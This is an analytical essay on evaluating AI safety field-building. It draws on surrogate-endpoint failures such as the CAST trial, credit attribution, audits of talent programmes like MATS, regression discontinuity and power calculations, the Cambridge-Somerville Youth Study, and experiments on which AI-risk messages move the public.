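The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did check whether the drugs improved survival, in patients whose arrhythmia caused mild symptoms or none. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. The arrhythmia responded in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned those patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the proxy, arrhythmia, in every patient whose survival the trial compared.

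The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. According to the final figures in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

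A doctor prescribing these drugs would have struggled to notice the harm. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen, on average, one or two deaths in ten months, compared with about 0.7 without the drugs. Each death would have looked like a result of the heart disease that the drugs were meant to treat, and the patients' heart traces would still have suggested that the drugs were working.

The trial does not show how many of the 200,000 users died because of the drugs, since many users had more dangerous arrhythmias than the trial's patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, criticizes doctors for later extending the result to kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered.

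Surrogates do not always fail, and the same surrogate can correctly predict the benefit of one treatment but mislead about others. Fleming and DeMets give an example involving cholesterol, though their paper is largely a collection of failures and so cannot show how common they are. Across 50 trials of various treatments, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total mortality ended up 1% higher. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

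Fleming and DeMets summed up the general point as "A correlate does not a surrogate make." They accept even blood pressure, a quick measure for testing a new pill, as a reliable surrogate only for low-dose diuretics, which had been shown to reduce deaths and strokes. By that standard, evaluators would need to check signatures or job placements separately for each kind of campaign or programme, against an outcome that nobody can yet observe.

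### Why claims of credit add up to too much

Even when the counterfactual is known perfectly, adding up several organisations' claims can give the wrong total. Suppose three groups each spent $1 million to pass a bill. One drafted it, one found the votes and one persuaded the governor, and the bill would have failed if any one of them had not taken part. Each can truthfully say that the law depended on its work. A funder who adds up their reports will count three laws at $1 million each, when there is one law that cost $3 million.

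The opposite happens when any two of the groups would have been enough. Removing one then changes nothing, so each group's counterfactual effect is zero, even though the law would not have passed if none of them had acted. The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to make the shares add up. It considers every order in which the groups could have joined and credits each group with the fraction of orders in which its arrival changes the result.

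| What the law needed | Effect of removing each one alone | Sum of those effects | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3 each |
| Any two of three groups | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 each |
| A senator and either of two groups | Senator 1, groups 0 and 0 | 1 | Senator 2/3, groups 1/6 each |

The one-at-a-time claims are still the right guide to some decisions. If two of three essential groups are certain to act, whether the law passes depends on the third group's $1 million. But it is a mistake to apply this reasoning to all three groups and then judge the field by the sum of their claims.

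Organisations can make the same error in reverse when they assess harm. If five organisations each help to publicise the promise of AGI, and any four would have been enough to set off a race, each can truthfully say that the race would have happened without it. A field could therefore count each shared success several times and leave out its shared failures, even if every organisation's claim is true.

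### Did the AI safety movement bring interpretability forward?

Interpretability is research into what AI models learn internally and why they behave as they do. Some people in AI safety count its growth among the movement's achievements, while sceptics think it would have grown anyway.

The case for the movement rests mainly on one branch, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah. Between March 2020 and April 2021, he and other researchers at OpenAI published Circuits, a series that explained parts of image-recognition models from their internal connections. Some of them then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the community that formed around this work as a movement of AI safety researchers who think interpretability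 is important for philosophical reasons.

They also credit it with advances. Most interpretability work on images at the time highlighted which pixels mattered, so studying circuits was new. In language models, the community discovered "induction heads", components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, whereas earlier studies had described such components individually. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, agree that the early circuits work laid the foundation of the modern field, and that safety motivates many of its studies.

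*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* objects that people who imagine history without the movement tend to assume that AI companies, which paid for much of this work, would have focused on safety anyway. It imagines a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, never speaks to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. The post acknowledges that arguing from fiction is dangerous, and it can show only that such a history is plausible.

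Sceptics can point to a much longer record of interpretability research. Barez and colleagues trace it to before 1986, the year Geoffrey Hinton showed that neural networks could learn features people could interpret. Academics who study language models were publishing on the models' internal workings by 2016. They had a popular workshop by 2018 and a track at their field's main conference by 2020, a year before the Circuits researchers turned to language. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, current work often reinvents the academics' methods and rediscovers their findings. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the same complaint and the reply that mechanistic explanations go deeper. Companies also have commercial reasons to understand products their customers must trust.

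Several of the problems above make the movement's contribution hard to determine. Powerful language models are a common cause, since they drew academics into interpretability and safety researchers from images to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that academics now have financial and social reasons to apply the label "mechanistic" to work they might have done anyway, so the number of papers with that label is a poor proxy for what the movement contributed. Once both communities were studying the same models and borrowing each other's ideas, no part of the field remained as an untreated comparison.

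The effect of drawing people into a field depends on how many would have joined anyway. As a rough model with invented numbers, suppose that 200 people work on interpretability, that safety concerns brought in 100 of them, and that the field would have grown at a rate of 0.25 a year (about 28%) either way. If none of those 100 would otherwise have joined, the field has reached its present size ln(200/100)/0.25, or about 2.8 years, early. If half of them would have joined anyway, the figure falls to ln(200/150)/0.25, or about 1.2 years. In both cases, safety concerns sped up the field's growth rather than creating it, and no survey has established which case is closer to the truth.

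The histories support a narrower claim better than either sweeping one. The movement probably hastened the attempt to reverse-engineer models circuit by circuit, but did less for interpretability as a whole, which was already growing in universities. But Saphra is an author of both *Mechanistic?* and the 2026 survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent histories would be.

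Getting interpretability sooner would lower AI risk only if the research helps more than it harms. Barez and colleagues think it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. Some people also worry that understanding models helps companies make them more capable. One commenter on the LessWrong post *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major difference to capabilities. This is only an impression, and a company that had done so might not have told anyone.

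## Surveys and records of people trained for AI safety work

Laura Thomas-Walters, a specialist in programme evaluation who was new to AI safety, carried out the audit that found no comparison group in MATS's alumni survey. In 2026 she reviewed the results that 17 AI safety talent programmes had published about themselves. No programme had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. Those that discussed their counterfactual impact relied on participants' own guesses about it.

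| What a programme might publish | Programmes that did, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Thomas-Walters used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each one against the programme's live page. This method can only show what programmes make public, so a programme that followed up its rejected applicants but kept the results private would score the same as one that never followed them up. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times, in great detail, without releasing the results. Those investigations may well have improved the funder's decisions, but other programmes can't learn from them and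 outsiders can't check how they handled the counterfactual.

Better-funded programmes did not seem to disclose more. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has raised $35 million. It claims that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such roles or say how many graduates it counted. AI Safety Camp has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it. Kidd attributed this to the camp's trouble raising money, which gave it a reason to commission an assessment when richer programmes had none.

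Holton and Yagudin, the outside assessors, disclose in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that the directors of their firm, including Yagudin, are alumni of the camp, though Holton investigated independently. Even so, they warn that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who may not have needed it to enter the field.

### What the alumni figures can support

BlueDot has published an analysis of an older course, its 2022 course on AI alignment, that is much better than its 25% claim would suggest. The organisers received 450 applications and made 342 offers. They judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. Two years later they sent a survey and searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, and counted 123 of the 342 (36%) working roughly full time in the field.

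That is 105 newcomers. BlueDot noted that 85 of them had already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied, and said the course had helped them enter the field sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £1,400 for each newcomer and £7,500 for each of the 20. If only half of the 20 are in the field because of the course, the cost is £15,000 for each of those 10.

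Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. They described their plans in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some people with no interest in AI safety at the start of that year would have become interested anyway, and the number of jobs in the field was growing fast. The organisers also did not know who attended the sessions in 2022, so the 123 may include people who accepted a place but attended few sessions. Searching the public profiles of the 108 applicants who got no offer would have given at least a rough comparison.

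A MATS alumni survey received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. On a separate question about timing, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

The missing replies alone leave a wide range for the true share of alumni who agree. If the 78% refers to all 72 respondents, that share could be anywhere from 36%, if all the nonrespondents would have disagreed, to 90%, if they would all have agreed. Replies from all alumni would remove that uncertainty, but MATS would still not know whether the alumni had guessed correctly.

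About 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own. She may be right, but willingness to take part unpaid can also mean that the fellowship offered something they could not get elsewhere, such as a good mentor.

Kidd's best evidence comes from founders. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus said that his group's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. These accounts are more informative than a survey answer of "probably", because a founder knows which meetings and introductions led to the organisation. But founders are also the alumni with the most reason to be grateful, and Hobbhahn has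 since become a MATS mentor.

The 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni deserves less weight. The account of it comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website of analyses that describes MATS's data as an insider would, but MATS does not appear to have confirmed publicly that the site is its own. The figures are also inconsistent. According to the site's page on alumni, 50–80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but the table on that page shows between 83% and 100% in every cohort. For the most recent cohort, with 18 respondents, the table shows 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models). According to the same page, alumni name skills less often than connections and a stronger CV, but improved skill is the most common single answer, with 32 mentions. Until MATS vouches for the analysis, it is a poor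 basis for any claim about where alumni work.

The headline figure has also changed meaning between advertisements. In the call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In the call for summer 2026, it said that about 80% of alumni were, with no graduation cutoff. Recent graduates have had less time to find a job or leave one, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

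Chris Clay used the profiles of 647 alumni, so his results do not depend on anyone answering a survey. He found that the proportion still working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure. He cautioned that he had worked quickly, with AI tools and without a formal definition of working in AI safety, and that the results were only a rough guide. People who have left the field may also be slow to update their profiles.

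His data are more useful for showing how many programmes can claim the same person. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% went on to another fellowship, and 15% of MATS alumni had done one before MATS. If each fellowship reports such a person as its own success, one career is counted two or three times. A high placement rate at MATS also can't show what MATS added to people whom other programmes had already trained.

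### Comparing the people who just got in with those who just missed

Most programmes reject a large majority of applicants, score their applications and keep the scores. Thomas-Walters therefore proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants on either side of the admission threshold. It needs no lottery and no new cohort:

1. The programme fixes its outcome in advance. She suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
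2. It takes the scores from a past round and finds the score at which admission began.
3. Researchers look up what became of applicants near that threshold, mostly from LinkedIn and conference proceedings, so nobody has to answer a survey.
4. They fit one line showing how the outcome changes with the score among people who just missed, and another among people who just got in.
5. They extend both lines to the threshold. The gap between the lines at that point is the estimated effect of admission.

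A hypothetical example shows why the lines matter. A programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more out of 100. Of applicants who scored 60, 40% later work in the field, and the share rises steadily to 50% just below 70. It jumps to 62% at 70, then rises steadily to 72% at 80. Across this range, 67% of admitted applicants and 45% of rejected ones later work in the field, a difference of 22 percentage points. The jump at the threshold is only 12 points. The other 10 arise because stronger applicants are more likely to work in the field whether or not they are admitted.

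The design assumes that only admission changes abruptly at the threshold. This is plausible if selectors can't tell close candidates apart, and some evidence suggests they can't. When a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again, the average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who performed best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

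According to the MATS selection site, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test that predicted admission had almost no relationship with those ratings. But mentors rate only the people MATS admits, who differ less from one another than applicants do, so these measures would probably predict ratings better across the whole applicant pool.

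MATS itself would be poorly suited to this design. If *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, from the same unconfirmed site, is accurate, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. A first screen and a composite score reduced them to 804 for mentors to review. The mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 were waitlisted. The score had a clear threshold, but applicants just above it almost never got an offer. Their chance of admission was therefore barely higher than that of people just below, and the design needs a jump in that chance to measure an effect.

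Dozens of mentors, each with a separate ranking, made the decision that mattered. Researchers could still use Thomas-Walters's simpler fallback and directly compare people who received offers with those on the waiting list, but they would have to assume that the mentors' preferences had little to do with who would have succeeded without an offer.

An applicant who narrowly missed a place at MATS may also join a different fellowship a few months later. The comparison then measures the difference between MATS and the next best programme. That is the right figure for a donor choosing between fellowships, but it could be close to zero even if fellowships as a whole did a lot of good.

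One person pointed out in reply to the audit that programmes could run a retrospective study privately and publish it only if they liked the result. Thomas-Walters recommended publicly registering the outcomes and analysis beforehand, and having someone judge each career without knowing whether the person had been a fellow. She added that applicants supplied their details for an admission decision, so a programme would need their consent or a documented legal justification to use the data in research.

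### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that 80% of fellows are still in the field at the chosen date, and that 65% of equally good people would have been there without the fellowship. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a plain comparison needs the following number in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135.

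The number rises steeply as the effect shrinks.

| In the field with the fellowship | Without it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 135 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

ARENA, a training programme with about 30 places per cohort, would need five cohorts to reach 135 people. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, would need nine to twelve. A study comparing the 126 people offered places in a MATS round with the 63 on its waiting list would have about a 57% chance of detecting the 15-point difference, and pooling two such rounds would raise that to about 86%. These figures assume that researchers can trace everyone and that the groups are otherwise alike.

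A regression discontinuity needs many more people because it has to separate the effect of being admitted from the effect of having a high score, and the two are closely correlated. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold is in the middle and the regression lines on either side are parallel, the required sample is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2/π), or about 2.75, which raises it from 135 people to roughly 370. Thomas-Walters accepted that most programmes are too small to run the study alone and proposed pooling them. A pooled study could show whether fellowships work on average but would be much less able to show which ones work.

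Someone who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that, in a study that was too small, a programme's modest but worthwhile effect would not reach statistical significance, and readers would conclude that the programme did nothing.

The nearest example from a neighbouring community comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its EAGx conferences are one way it recruits and connects people. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), who were on the committee for EAGxAustralia 2023, surveyed attendees before the conference and again six months later. They compared the change in attendees' attitudes and behaviour with the change among people who had not gone. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, if both would have changed at the same pace without the conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh found no effect on behaviour after six months.

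Organisers who report that their own event made no visible difference deserve some credence, but the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Even if its 78 respondents had been split equally between the groups, the effect would have had to be about 0.63 standard deviations, which is large for a weekend, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Critics noted that the groups had differed at the start and that only about 5% of the people invited to the comparison group had replied. One of the people responsible for EAGx events said the study would not change their plans, partly because it was small and partly because they think most of the value comes from a few attendees who find a new job or collaborator. That may be true, but it also means that finding no average effect could hardly have changed their minds.

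### Speed, mentors and a few exceptional fellows

Kidd objected that the audit measured MATS against the wrong goal. He wrote that MATS tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It picks the strongest applicants, many of whom would presumably have found work in the field eventually.

A study should therefore measure when people enter the field as well as whether they do. Suppose a fellowship brings 100 people into the field six months early, when all of them would have arrived within a year anyway. A study that checks on everyone after 18 months would find no difference, even though the fellowship added 50 years of work. Thomas-Walters agreed that speed mattered and noted that researchers can also measure the time to a first job from public records. If AI is developing as fast as Kidd believes, those six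 months may also be worth more than the same amount of time later.

Kidd was less open to randomisation. Someone with experience of global health work had suggested that MATS choose by lottery among its best applicants for one round. Kidd answered that the mentors, who are unpaid volunteers, choose the fellows, and that the best mentors will work only with the best applicants. MATS regards mentors as its main clients and cannot make them take a fellow. Kidd also thought AGI might be only a few years away, so a weaker cohort would be a serious loss.

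According to Kidd, the most important results, such as new organisations and field-defining research, take 6 to 18 months to appear. Several more cohorts can start in 18 months. After the summer 2023 programme, MATS had estimated that it would take 3 to 12 months before anyone could judge a fellow's research and career. The person who suggested the lottery thought that measuring the effect on careers might take three to five years, and researchers have followed participants in some social programmes for decades.

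These are good reasons not to hold a lottery, but they mostly don't apply to a retrospective comparison. Thomas-Walters observed that looking up past applicants would not require any mentor to accept an unwanted fellow or make any cohort weaker. The 18 months passed long ago for the oldest cohorts. Kidd has said that MATS is preparing an updated impact analysis, which could include such a comparison.

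A harder problem is that a handful of people may produce most of the benefit. In its account of summer 2023, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows were responsible for most of the programme's impact. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, similarly estimated that the best three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together. Comparing applicants near the admission threshold would leave those three out, since they were never close to rejection. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to marginal applicants.

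Neither side has data that would settle this. If one person in a cohort of 60 accounts for half its value, the programme's worth depends largely on what that person would have done otherwise, and studying more ordinary fellows would not reveal that. Detailed histories of the few most successful alumni, including testimony from people who hired or funded them, would be more informative than another average across fellows. Harm could be just as concentrated, since one alumnus who founds a company that speeds up AI development might do more harm than many useful placements do good.

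ML4Good, which was not among the 17 programmes, gave the most practical response to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gave a response rate, tried to allow for people who had not answered, included a full cost per outcome and stated its caveats. ML4Good had also fixed the outcome measures before sending the survey. The assessment had no comparison group, which ML4Good said it would aim to add for its next cohort. ML4Good had already done most of what the audit asked for, which suggests that other programmes may also hold more evidence than they publish.

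### Would someone else have taken the job?

A comparison of applicants can estimate whether a fellow would have found a job in AI safety anyway, but not whether the employer would have found somebody equally good. If a fellowship puts 15 extra people into the field and employers would have filled 10 of those posts just as well without it, the field has gained only 5 people.

How much training programmes add depends on what the field is short of. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed its talent needs, estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, roughly twice the number of full-time workers an earlier count found in the entire field in 2025. She thinks the field instead lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. On her figures, many junior posts would have had another good candidate. Fellowships could still help employers by screening applicants,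 and some fellows will start organisations that create new posts.

Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire a fellow, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. Asking would take a few minutes per hire. It would also reveal failed searches, which are better evidence of a shortage than the number of placements.

### Whether a job at a frontier company helps

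Placement figures usually treat a job at a company building frontier AI like a job anywhere else in the field. MATS, for example, wrote that more than 200 alumni worked at well-known organisations, and its list included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the UK AI Security Institute and small non-profits. When asked how many alumni in his data worked at frontier companies, Clay estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked there outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety, so the total including those teams was higher.

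The obvious worry is those 30, some of whom may now be making AI more capable with skills that a safety programme helped them acquire. The effect of the people on safety teams is also disputed. They can study models that outsiders never see and may catch a dangerous behaviour before release. But they may also make the product easier to sell, or help the company look careful enough that regulators leave it alone.

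Kidd himself gave an example of the difficulty, noting that AI safety researchers seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has been good or bad for safety. The technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model more reliable. A company may then feel comfortable releasing a more capable model. Anyone who helped develop the technique would count as a successful placement whichever view is right.

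The usual alumni data, even if accurate, could not show that a programme does no harm. Placement is a surrogate for lower risk, and a programme can improve placement while increasing risk. One person who replied to the audit nevertheless said that programmes "certainly aren't hurting anyone", and told them to stop worrying about measurement and assume that they work.

Suppose a perfect randomised trial, with everyone traced and every vacancy accounted for, shows that a fellowship adds 15 people to the field. Five work at frontier companies, and the ten who work elsewhere each reduce risk by one unit. If each person at a frontier company reduces risk by three units, the fellowship lowers risk by 25 units overall. If each raises it by three, the fellowship raises risk by five. The trial would show 15 extra placements in both cases.

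## Randomised experiments on social programmes and on AI-risk messages

A randomised trial can show that a programme does harm if the trial measures the right outcome and runs long enough. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which tried to keep boys near Boston out of crime, met both conditions.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clark Cabot, a professor, founded the study in 1935. Brandon Welsh, its present director, says in the podcast episode *When Helping Hurts* that Cabot was appalled by the rate of reoffending among boys from the Boston juvenile court and wanted to reach boys before they ended up there. Cabot was convinced that what people now call mentoring would work, but he had no evidence and wanted a proper test. Welsh says the study is now recognised as the first randomised experiment on a social programme.

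*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the participants as underprivileged boys aged 5 to 13. Some had a reputation for being difficult, and others seemed average. According to NZ Skeptics, the organisers matched 325 pairs of boys by age and background, then randomly assigned one boy in each pair to the programme. Later comparisons used the 253 pairs that remained after 1942.

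Each boy in the programme had a counsellor, who also worked with his family where possible. The counselling lasted five years on average, and some boys also went to summer camp. Boys in the control group only supplied information about themselves. The study prohibited its social workers from working with them (McCord, 2009).

Researchers compared the two groups in 1948 and 1956 and found no difference in crime. In 1975 and 1976, Joan McCord of Drexel University traced the men through the records of courts, mental hospitals and alcoholism clinics. In *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978), she reported that the treated men had done worse than the controls in crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. According to a summary from Northeastern University, the treated men were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to suffer from alcoholism,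 mental illness, high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to have died before age 35.

The treated men spoke well of the programme, and McCord wrote that anyone going by their accounts alone would have thought it had helped them. The men could remember that a counsellor was kind, but like the fellowship alumni who guess what they would have done otherwise, they could only guess how their lives would have gone without one.

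A comparison without random assignment would probably have missed the harm too. If the counsellors had chosen the boys who seemed to need them most, people would have blamed any later crimes on the trouble those boys were already in. The study removed that explanation by tossing a coin to decide which boy in each pair got a counsellor.

The randomised experiment needed a long follow-up to reveal the programme's harm. If the researchers had stopped in 1956, they would have concluded that the programme was useless but harmless, though they had too few boys to be sure of either. With 253 boys in each group and 20% of the controls committing crimes, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if about 31% or more of the treated boys commit crimes. Some of the harm, such as heart disease, could not have appeared by 1956, because few men have it in their twenties.

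McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, which weakens her result. Testing 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Several bad results are harder to attribute to chance than one, but crime, drinking and early death tend to occur together, so they are not independent confirmations.

Her analysis also kept men whose matched partner was missing, which partly undoes the matching. This hardly matters for results from official records, since she found records for 494 of the 506 men, leaving at most 12 pairs incomplete. It matters more for job satisfaction, because only 347 men gave an interview or filled in a questionnaire.

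The reasons the programme did harm are less certain than the harm itself. Zane and his co-authors (2016) reviewed the explanations researchers have examined. Boys who went to summer camp had especially bad results, perhaps because they spent weeks with other boys who were in trouble. But the boys were not randomly assigned to camp, which weakens the evidence for this explanation. Welsh later began a fourth follow-up to learn whether the difference in deaths had persisted into old age or changed.

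### How far the case carries over to AI safety

McCord (2003) later stressed that the study had been carefully designed, adequately funded and well executed. She concluded that people should treat social programmes as interventions with "possibly toxic effects" and test all of them rigorously. She also discussed other programmes, which she chose because they had done harm in randomised trials. These examples show that a good programme can do harm, but they don't show how often this happens, and they are no reason to think that most AI safety fellowships harm anyone.

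The lesson that does carry over is that competent staff, grateful participants and two early evaluations with nothing alarming in them do not rule out harm. Cabot's counsellors had no signal comparable to the weekly stock levels that players saw in Sterman's beer game. AI safety fellowships mostly offer competent staff and grateful participants as reassurance, and none in Thomas-Walters's audit had published even a comparison with rejected applicants.

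The method carries over less well to AI safety fellowships. In Massachusetts, the harm fell on the treated boys, and the state kept records of it. If a fellowship contributed to an AGI race, the danger would fall equally on its fellows and the applicants it rejected. A thirty-year trial comparing the two groups could therefore show that the fellowship had damaged its fellows' careers or health, but it could not detect a harm that both groups shared with the rest of the world.

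Thirty years is also too long to wait when the technology changes within months. Messages are much easier to test, because a researcher can show different warnings to thousands of randomly chosen people in a week for a few dollars each.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings draw attention away from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, as critics often say. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different accounts of AI's risks and then measured their concern. Accounts of existential risk made people more worried about a catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants cared more about present harms throughout.

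The experiments were probably large enough to detect a sizeable distraction effect, but they could have missed a tiny one. If each had 3,600 participants in four equal groups, a comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, which is small.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the result to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

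Hoes's version fits the evidence better. One person can easily worry about both extinction and biased software. Critics could still be right that extinction crowds out other topics in newspapers, parliaments and funding decisions, where space, time and money are limited, because the experiments did not test this.

### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners usually want people to act, and messages about extinction have scored badly on that measure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs came first, children also did well, and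 existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages against one another but has no comparison group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether a theme such as jobs or existential risk persuaded anyone, whatever its rank among the six. The paper's abstract also overstates the results by calling existential risk the lowest theme "across all demographics", although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. With only three messages per theme, the wording of a single message can also strongly affect a theme's average. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health.

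Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which uses media campaigns to raise concern about AI. They argue that people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't relate to their own lives. But they admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI warnings.

People may also call a message compelling without acting on it. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

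Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In its preregistered March 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

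The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each message relative to the best one. If so, a score of 14 for the extinction message does not mean that it moved only 14% of people. The number of participants also limits how finely the messages can be compared. Social Change Lab's proposal on the grant-making site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups. If the final trial kept that plan, each group had about 430 people. With a baseline of 25% signing the petition, the trial could then reliably detect differences of about 9 percentage points or more between two groups. That is enough to distinguish a very good message from a very bad one, but not to rank messages with similar effects.

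The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The researchers assigned topics at random, not emotions, so campaigners can't conclude from this result that making people angry would lead them to act. People who are already politically active may both get angry more easily and sign more petitions.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier test of AI-risk stories. The most compelling story had an identifiable victim, killed or hurt by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only hypothetical story, since the others came from news reports, so its success could be due to the victim, the weapon or the freedom to invent details. None of these experiments rules out the possibility that extinction warnings would do better if they were told well.

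Even so, messages about extinction ranked near the bottom in two studies that used different methods in different countries. This is fair evidence that short warnings about extinction are a poor way to get ordinary people to sign petitions. It is weak evidence about how to persuade specialists or politicians, who may react differently to the same argument. ControlAI, for example, won its parliamentary signatures with a message about extinction.

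More signatures would not necessarily make AI safer, either. Someone angry about a data centre's water use may want only rules on water. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to general safeguards, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They concede that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots, or provoke the industry to fight back.

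### The Seismic Foundation's poll trend

A critic of extinction messages has cited a much more dramatic finding, attributed to the Seismic Foundation, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings about extinction increased. If true, this might suggest that the warnings backfired.

There are good reasons to doubt the figures. Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single survey can't show a two-year fall, so the 67% presumably comes from another poll, which may have asked different people a different question. The press release for the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) lists no such fall among the main findings and describes concern about AI as about to break into the mainstream. Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues cited the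 same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%.

Small choices in how pollsters report a question can produce a gap of that size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports a poll of 1,509 Americans in the summer of 2025.

| Who counts as concerned about loss of human oversight | Share |
|---|---|
| "Extremely" concerned only | 31% |
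| "Extremely" or "very" concerned | 58% |
| "Extremely", "very" or "somewhat" concerned | 85% |

All three figures come from the same set of answers. If one poll counts mild concern and a later one doesn't, concern will seem to fall sharply even if nobody has changed their mind.

Other polls don't clearly show a collapse. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 Americans in early 2025 and found that worry about AI had been rising since 2023. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, calls the evidence on changes over time mixed. These polls asked about AI in general rather than loss of control, so they don't directly contradict the Seismic figures. They do show how much a trend depends on the question asked.

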